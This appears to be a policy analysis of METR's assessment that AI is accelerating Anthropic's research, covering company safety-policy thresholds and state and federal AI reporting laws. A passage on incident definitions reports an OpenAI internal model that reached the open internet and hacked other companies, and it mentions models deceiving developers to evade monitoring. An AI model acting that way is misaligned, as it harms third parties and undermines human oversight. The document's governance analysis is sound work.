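In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain doesn't produce an equal gain for the company.

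METR (2026) had already objected to this kind of evidence in its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Cotra nevertheless finds the twelvefold figure surprisingly close to what a doubling would require. Her calculation goes backwards from the result:

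1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's part in it, she uses a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute grows as before, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times.
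3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the uplift has to be larger still to maintain it, perhaps tenfold.

She uses "tenfold" to mean what Redwood calls serial labour acceleration, and she doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring more people, however many.

Cotra's calculation can also count against METR's attribution. If AI could double the pace only by making researchers ten times as productive, then anyone who thinks it has really made them two or three times as productive should doubt that AI caused the doubling. Her figure agrees with the polls, but that agreement is evidence only to the extent that the polls are accurate.

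Much less uplift is needed under other assumptions. If METR's 80% is right, AI has to make progress only about 1.6 times as fast, which takes an uplift of a little over threefold by Redwood's formula. By the same formula, a true twelvefold uplift would make progress nearly three times as fast, at the top of METR's range. The gap could mean that staff exaggerate, or that the formula leaves out how much harder ideas have become to find. Without better data on uplift, the public figures are compatible with anything from about threefold to tenfold.

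### Did reasoning models arrive late?

Anthropic's acceleration started in late 2025, before its staff reported the largest gains from AI. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role at that time, and one of the possible causes had already sped up another company.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that dates from 2024, compares the progress of individual companies on Epoch's public index. Nearly all of the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no such change. Anthropic's own trend then steepened about twofold in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had. The frontier is therefore not moving four times as fast as it was before 2024, as it would be if two separate doublings had followed each other. Each company has sped up once. nostalgebraist asks why the second case shouldn't be the same as the first, with large-scale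 reinforcement learning for reasoning simply taking effect later at Anthropic.

This is the strongest alternative to METR's explanation, because OpenAI's acceleration came before coding agents could have caused it. It would also explain why Anthropic's earlier pace looks low and why the acceleration shrinks when METR includes other companies' models.

METR's position could still be right. The gains from a new training method might have started the acceleration and then begun to fade, while AI's growing help kept the pace up. Cotra's third step describes why this would take more and more help. But OpenAI's progress stayed on a roughly straight line after its own acceleration, without any obvious fading. To show that AI now deserves most of the credit at Anthropic, METR would need evidence that the benefits of reinforcement learning there would have declined without AI's help. METR had non-public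 data on the company's progress in reinforcement learning that might show this.

Future scores may help to separate the explanations. If reasoning training caused the faster growth, Anthropic's scores should stay on their new straight line or drift back towards the old one. If AI is the main cause, and its uplift to staff really has risen from sixfold to twelvefold within months, the line should soon bend upwards again, unless new ideas become harder to find and this cancels the gain. METR says that some growth rates have recently risen further and that it may have given this too little weight.

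### Well-specified tasks

METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks because the AECI, like other benchmarks, focuses on work whose results are easy to verify. Progress on the rest of the research process could be much slower.

Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, but he makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company hasn't published anything as detailed. OpenAI's experience is a reason to suspect the same gap at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that one exists. Similarly detailed records of how Anthropic's agents perform on real research tasks would be more useful than a more precise index value.

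METR notes that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' effect in the real world, so it could also understate progress.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. That material includes METR's detailed description of its data, its analysis of bottlenecks and its reasons for crediting AI. METR says that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

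Readers can therefore redraw the AECI graph, as dprkay did, but they can't test the argument that leads from the graph to AI or look for mistakes in how METR combined its evidence. This matters more because, according to METR, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

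Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks that concern METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision but says it is still weighing the question.

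His argument is convincing for details of a new training method. It applies less clearly to general figures, such as how much of the acceleration METR attributes to each cause, though even those could reveal which approach is working. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can say what kinds of information the company withheld.

Anthropic had an unusually large commercial interest in the assessment because it was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Faster progress might attract investors, but evidence that AI is accelerating its own development might alarm regulators, so it isn't clear which finding the company would have preferred. McCandlish says the process with METR began earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, according to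 KSL, although AI companies give it free access to their models. None of this suggests that the sale shaped METR's conclusions, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence investors could read.

### Anthropic's reply

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of the pace, where the company stands relative to its safety policy, and new precautions.

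Anthropic's published estimates of how much AI speeds up research had been rising before METR published its own. Mowshowitz notes that after the August statement that AI did not yet make research twice as fast, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The Haiku 5.5 card then gave 1.7 times. Part of the increase comes from newer data and different measures, so research did not necessarily speed up by that much within a few weeks.

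METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy.

### Will the acceleration continue?

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding covers only continued progress, which does not require continued acceleration. However, METR thinks there is a significant risk that better models will increase the acceleration.

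Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks a similar extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He was mainly surprised that others, including METR, were surprised, since the companies had been saying much the same thing. Todd instead extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

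The qualifier "naive" is important in these forecasts because Anthropic's public data contain only one change of pace, followed by a year that a straight line fits fairly well. Compounding would require the pace to keep rising.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a more careful distinction. He now thinks it much likelier that AI will fully automate AI research soon, because AI is better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without additional compute. That depends on three links in the feedback loop:

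- **From better AI to more research labour.** A moderate rise on the index seems to have brought a large increase in useful labour, so Davidson considers this link stronger than he used to.
- **From more labour to more research effort.** If AI labour has roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of compute, the strictest bottleneck theories are wrong. But compute could still become a limit later, which Davidson always thought more likely.
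- **From more effort to better AI.** Some of the recent progress came from research becoming easier, as with reinforcement learning, and he takes this as evidence that a given effort achieves more than he had thought.

Davidson's scheme also applies to those who doubt METR's attribution. If reinforcement learning caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, AI contributes less to research labour than METR believes, but research effort has been more productive than expected. Anyone who accepts that Anthropic has sped up must therefore raise their estimate of at least one link in the scheme. Doubters can still object that a new training method may give its boost only once, and Davidson leaves open whether many improvements depend on ever larger training runs.

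## Thresholds in company safety policies

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled matters partly because Anthropic had already named a doubling as the point where stronger precautions should apply. Companies write such thresholds into their safety policies so that they decide what to do before they have a finished model and a launch date.

A threshold needs a defined level, evidence that would show the company has reached it, and a precaution the company will then take. Suppose a company promises to protect its models better once AI makes its research twice as fast. The promise is of little use if nobody has agreed on the starting pace, or if the better protection takes a year to build and the company only begins when it reaches the threshold.

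*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the original design of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which required specific safeguards at each capability level. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that design with version 3.0, arguing that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

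### Anthropic's definition

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. One is substitution, where Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the rate.
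- The rate is double both "the rate we'd expect" and the fastest rate observed over at least three model generations, without significant AI contributions to research.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The requirement of three model generations applies only to the old pace, so Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a doubling to last. Because the wording includes "expect", it doesn't have to wait for a doubling to happen either.

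Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic notes that making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace, which is consistent with Redwood's arithmetic.

As precautions, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development work and search the logs for problems, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that an outsider has reviewed. It recommends a much higher standard for the industry as a whole, under which a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not steal its models and cause a catastrophe, that even its own chief executive could not get around the controls,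 and that its models are unlikely to have dangerous goals. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting this standard alone.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would judge that a model had done so if it was a research agent better than human scientists, or if it led to a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The framework requires stronger security at High, and at Critical OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

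The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. Google reaches the acceleration level when its use of AI in development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. The framework calls for tighter security and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. The call for a safety case covers large-scale use inside the company as well as public release.

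| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | Must it last? | Must AI be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Autonomy | All research staff and their cost | No | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Acceleration | Expected pace, and fastest pace over three or more generations | No, but it must seem likely to increase | Plausibly, for a substantial part |
| OpenAI, High | Uplift | Researchers in 2024 | No | Yes |
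| OpenAI, Critical | Autonomy or acceleration | Pace in 2024 | Several months, for acceleration | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Acceleration | Historical rates, without dates | Not stated | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Autonomy | Any team working on AI, and its cost | No | Not applicable |

### One company, several verdicts

Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on a capability index and now improve by 20. Half of the extra 10 points comes from AI's help with research and half from more chips. People still direct all the research, so the company has not reached any of the levels that require autonomy.

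The company has probably crossed Google DeepMind's acceleration level. Without AI it would gain 15 points a year, so AI makes its progress a third faster, which most people would call substantial. But the framework gives no number, and Google could reasonably decide otherwise.

OpenAI's High threshold is uplift equivalent to giving each researcher an engineering assistant. By Redwood's formula, a one-third increase in the pace of AI progress corresponds to researchers being about twice as productive. An assistant might increase productivity by less than that, so OpenAI has probably reached High. It is nowhere near Critical, which would require progress at five times the 2024 pace for months.

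Anthropic's acceleration threshold can be read in two ways, which lead to different results. Twenty points is double the fastest pace the company has sustained. If "the rate we'd expect" means the rate expected today without AI, the baseline is 15 points because of the extra chips, and the company falls well short of the 30 points a year, three times its old pace, that it would need to cross the threshold. If the phrase instead means the rate expected from the old trend, the baseline is 10 points, and the company passes as long as half of the gain counts as a substantial part, which it probably does.

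The strict reading fits the grammar better, but the looser one better explains why attribution is a separate condition. Under the strict reading, the pace is double what it would be without AI, so AI already accounts for half of it.

### Sixteen employees and a coarse question

Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy had a lower threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

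In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from research automated by Opus 4.6 was very low. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies a flaw in the survey's most important question, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which meant anything below a 50% chance, so an employee who thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same answer as one who thought it impossible.

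Five of the 16 had first chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. In the survey's title and introduction, Anthropic told staff that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and in one heading it referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but thought the wording could have nudged people towards low estimates.

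METR's more basic objection was that ruling out full automation does not rule out dramatic acceleration. Progress might still become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. A company that has to decide before release can't use evidence from public use, so the review is a stronger criticism of Anthropic's process than METR's agreement with the conclusion suggests.

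Anthropic could veto METR's review, but it let METR say publicly that a review was under way. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

### The July models

Anthropic's next risk report, published in mid-August, covered its models as of 15 July. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because the models had saturated its best task-based tests. Anthropic instead used its estimate that AI was not yet doubling the speed of research. Under the strict reading of the threshold, that estimate is the right evidence to use, and it puts the models below the threshold.

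One of those models, which Anthropic called Model 2, existed only inside the company. It was just 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, a lead that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* equates with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic specialised the model for internal work. If so, a general index could miss the kind of progress that the threshold is meant to catch.

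In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, but Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. METR, which saw a private version of the August report, found in its November review that even the older models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk was low. A threshold meant as an early warning can be crossed while the risk is still low, because it should come before the danger.

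Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment quoted by thezvi, writing that from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues for crediting AI with the acceleration, because a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it has lasted so long. This argument doesn't rule out a training method that keeps producing gains, as reinforcement learning may.

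Whether METR's central figures meet the threshold depends on which of the two readings is used. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as the old trend, which is close enough to two given the uncertainty, and METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration, which is clearly a substantial part. This supports Cotra if the comparison is with the old trend. But the same figures imply that progress was only about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which falls short on the strict reading. Cotra and Anthropic could therefore accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether the threshold has been met.

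METR's baseline may have been an unusually slow period. The policy's threshold is twice the fastest extended pace the company reached without much help from AI, so if Anthropic had an earlier, faster stretch of three generations, the 1.9 figure would be too high.

The dispute is entirely about acceleration, since neither METR nor Anthropic claims that the models can replace the research staff. In the reply that ETV Bharat prints, McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

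### Anthropic's declaration

Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's assessment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's share sale documents. In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the prospectus to say it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

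In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The July wording allows this, because an expected doubling is enough for Anthropic to cross the threshold.

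The split also makes it unclear which obligations the declaration triggers. Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. When a heavily redacted risk report covers such a model, Anthropic must obtain an outside review. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, Anthropic could argue that this duty doesn't apply yet.

Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations. It will delay as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay to match its competitors' precautions if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk. In any other situation, it would "strongly consider" a pause. Its original policy made a pause compulsory if the required safeguards weren't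 ready.

On 30 November, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists voluntary steps. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment first. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research immediately.

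Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. The blog adds that the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, before the declaration. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the author accepts that Anthropic postponed something. But if this was the same delay, the threshold can't have caused it.

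### Do the thresholds move?

thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. By August, Mowshowitz no longer took such documents literally. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he expected the company to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expected companies to act if a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the line, and he thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly made good decisions so far. His complaint is that a commitment made in advance is supposed to hold even when it later looks silly.

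The record gives him some support. Anthropic introduced an AI research threshold in October 2024 and has reworked it four times since, in March 2025 and in February, April and July 2026. Two weeks after it said that the entry-level threshold was getting hard to rule out, it replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no threshold at that level. Anthropic concedes in that version that adding earlier, more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. An earlier threshold would have been useful in 2026, when the company's assessment changed from "not yet" to "met" in three months.

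Some of the changes fixed real defects, though. The March 2025 acceleration test compared growth in effective training compute, a measure that combines compute with better methods, to the average for 2018 to 2024. Anthropic put that average at roughly 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace meant growth of about a thousandfold in a year. The test didn't depend on the cause of the growth, so a company could have crossed the threshold just by buying chips fast enough. The February 2026 wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress.

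July's change is the most contested in principle, since it took effect one week before the date the August report covers. Anthropic considered a case in which AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant or falls because research is getting harder. It decided that this case would not meet the threshold, which is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, because the pace might never rise. This is a defensible reading of what a feedback loop requires. The change did not affect Anthropic's own verdict in August, because the company didn't believe that AI was doubling its pace even compared with a world without AI.

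Fixed tests have also failed. Opus 4.6 saturated most of the tests meant to warn of automated research, and a company bound by them would have had to declare the threshold crossed, although METR agrees that it had not been. Flexible wording also let Anthropic make the November declaration even though, by its own account, no released model had met the threshold. Under a rule that counted only observed results, the company would have remained below the threshold for longer.

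A company can more easily defend flexibility in deciding whether it has reached a threshold than in deciding what to do next. The evidence on AI's contribution is too uncertain for a mechanical test, but a company can still commit to a precaution in advance, as OpenAI did for its Critical level. Anthropic could also answer much of Mowshowitz's criticism with little extra work by judging each new model under both the old and new wording for a year after every revision. Readers would then know whether the revision had changed the result.

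## How governments can obtain reliable figures

Anthropic used data that hardly anyone outside the company has seen to judge whether it had met its own threshold. Governments face the same problem with every developer, because the companies that hold the most informative data gain from some figures and lose from others. Sarma and colleagues found a lack of systematic reporting at AI companies, and the same is true of the leading hardware vendors.

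### Reasons to report high and reasons to report low

A high figure can attract investors, customers and recruits. Toner and colleagues warn that companies may share data selectively to support a story that brings in investment. A low figure can help a company avoid expensive precautions, and Chan and colleagues think some companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Publishing nothing protects a company's methods from rivals, since how it uses models in research may be part of its competitive advantage.

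A company can usually serve any of these interests without lying, because it can choose among true figures. A company in Anthropic's position could give investors its staff's estimate of a twelvefold productivity gain, and give a regulator the 1.6-fold speed-up implied by METR's figures. A ban on false statements wouldn't stop this, so the government would have to decide for itself which quantity it wants and how companies should measure it.

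### What outsiders can estimate and what companies volunteer

Public estimates need no cooperation from the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent researchers start by partly reconstructing headcount from LinkedIn and estimating the distribution of compute from spending. Anyone can check the calculations. But spending doesn't show in detail what the chips do, and a chip costs the same whether it runs an automated AI researcher or answers customers' questions.

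The information needed for such estimates has also become scarcer. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training method and data in 2020. In 2024, many companies stopped disclosing even the compute used for pretraining.

Voluntary disclosure reveals much more, as Anthropic's automation index did, but each company chooses what to measure and when to publish, and can stop publishing when the trend becomes awkward. Outsiders can check the result only if the company allows it. Toner and colleagues add that the data is also patchy because companies have little incentive to spend money collecting it.

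Companies also tell officials things that they don't publish. Some participants with government experience at Toner and colleagues' workshop praised companies' willingness to share information informally. One US channel for this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that runs voluntary technical partnerships with developers. Unlike readers of a system card, officials can ask follow-up questions, but they still depend on the company for the answers.

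### What the state laws require

Three US states have laws that cover some of what happens inside AI companies. California's came first and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

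Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing risk, including "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". The framework must also describe how the company reviews the risks before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", though the act doesn't define "extensively". Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use.

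These clauses don't require a company to report AI's share of its research, how much AI speeds up its staff's work, or its pace of progress. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps create or release a weapon, such as a biological one, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition doesn't include faster research, though a company could choose to assess it as a factor that makes such an incident more likely.

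Suppose a company builds a model that doubles the company's pace of research, and only its own staff can use the model. The act requires a public transparency report when a company deploys a new model, but "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so the company owes no report. In its quarterly summary, it could write that it had assessed the risk from internal use and found it low. It would have complied with the act, and California might still not know that the pace of research had doubled.

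The quarterly summaries are confidential. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need may read them, and the public can't request them. The act lets officials pass incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. A company that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer.

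SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer without such a role who knows how much of the research is automated would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Toner and colleagues point out that most existing protections concern illegal conduct, and automating research is legal.

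New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. But New York's regulator has a little more power. A company can change the three-month schedule only if the state agrees, and the state may share the summaries of internal risk with other government bodies. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each.

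Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which requires similar summaries (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026) and adds yearly audits. The table compares the three laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
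| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |

Incident reports could reveal a lot about automated research, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Most incidents count only if someone is hurt or the damage is enormous. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Fist and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model, used only inside the company, that reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. They believe neither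 California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose it.

### Europe and the federal bills

Chan and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute for the models it covers. This would help separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of work done by AI. But Toner and colleagues found that neither the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI nor SB 53 does much to reveal how far AI research is automated. They also warn that the AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. Such a model could therefore speed up AI research without European oversight until the company offers it, or a successor, to European customers.

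The US government briefly had a stronger tool. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it powers over industry for national defence, to collect information privately from AI developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never completed it, according to Fist and colleagues.

Two bills in Congress would also cover internal models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risk from internal use, much like the state laws. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, is more relevant to recursive self-improvement because it would require a report on an internal model that, "when unprompted", has shown that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research and development.

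The word "unprompted" could make the bill much less effective. At Anthropic, even the tasks that Claude leads begin with a prompt from a person. If regulators read the word literally, a company could automate most of its research through prompts and never have to file a report. A reporting trigger based on how much work the model does, regardless of who started it, would be harder to avoid.

### Confidential reports and pooled totals

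Chan and colleagues propose that governments build confidential reporting systems, possibly pooling the results across the industry. They pick four of their fourteen metrics as good candidates: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers, with detailed reports for the government and general ones for the public.

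Pooling figures protects individual companies, but it can hide the one that matters most. Suppose AI leads 20% of the research at each of five companies, and a year later the average is 28%. All five may have risen to 28%, which looks like the gradual spread of a useful tool. Or four may have stayed at 20% while the fifth rose to 60%, in which case the fifth may be close to a feedback loop that the others haven't started. The government therefore needs the individual figures, even if it publishes only the average.

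An average across so few companies doesn't hide individual figures very well. If four of the five have already published their own shares, anyone can use the average to work out the fifth. Publishing a range or a direction of change would reveal less.

Confidential reports can include details that no company would publish, but fewer people can notice a mistake in them. An agency that receives them would need staff who can check the analysis, and the power to ask for the records used to produce a figure.

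### Audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, the company must hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" each year (DLA Piper 2026, quoting the law). California and New York instead require companies to describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment".

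Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the safeguards for the auditor's independence. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The report must also describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. However, the company still hires the auditor, who will probably want to be rehired the following year.

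The law firm DLA Piper says the audit under Illinois's AI safety law covers compliance with the section on safety frameworks, while Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering the act's obligations more generally. On either reading, the auditor checks only compliance, so a company could pass every year without anyone measuring how much of its research is done by AI.

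The audit could still produce useful figures indirectly. If a company's framework includes a threshold for automated research, an auditor checking compliance has to ask how the company decided whether it had crossed that threshold. METR's criticism of Anthropic's 16-person survey is the kind of finding such an audit might produce. But these audits also give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since an auditor can't easily find a violation of a vague promise. A government that wants a particular figure would therefore have to request it explicitly.

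At the federal level, there is only a voluntary White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Courts cannot enforce the accord, so it gives the government no right to see an auditor's findings. Its value will depend on whether the companies ask their auditors to answer a specific question about automated research, and whether anyone publishes the answers.

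### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside an AI company can watch people use the models, ask an engineer why a run failed, and notice when the official metric no longer matches what staff do, whereas an auditor who visits once a year sees records that the company has had time to prepare.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having such embedded outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest published example of what such evaluators might achieve, but it didn't result from the pledge, because METR had started work a month earlier. METR also worked for a limited period and on negotiated terms, which let Anthropic redact the public version.

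An evaluator embedded in an AI company can inform the government only if its contract with the company allows it. The important terms cover whether the evaluator may speak to officials without the company's permission, whether the company can end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding, and who decides on redactions. If the company controls all of these, the government may learn no more than the company would have announced publicly, though the company may learn a lot.

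Fist and colleagues want CAISI to place government employees inside AI companies, where they could observe major research projects, internal deployments and attitudes to risk. They also want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. CAISI would have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet.

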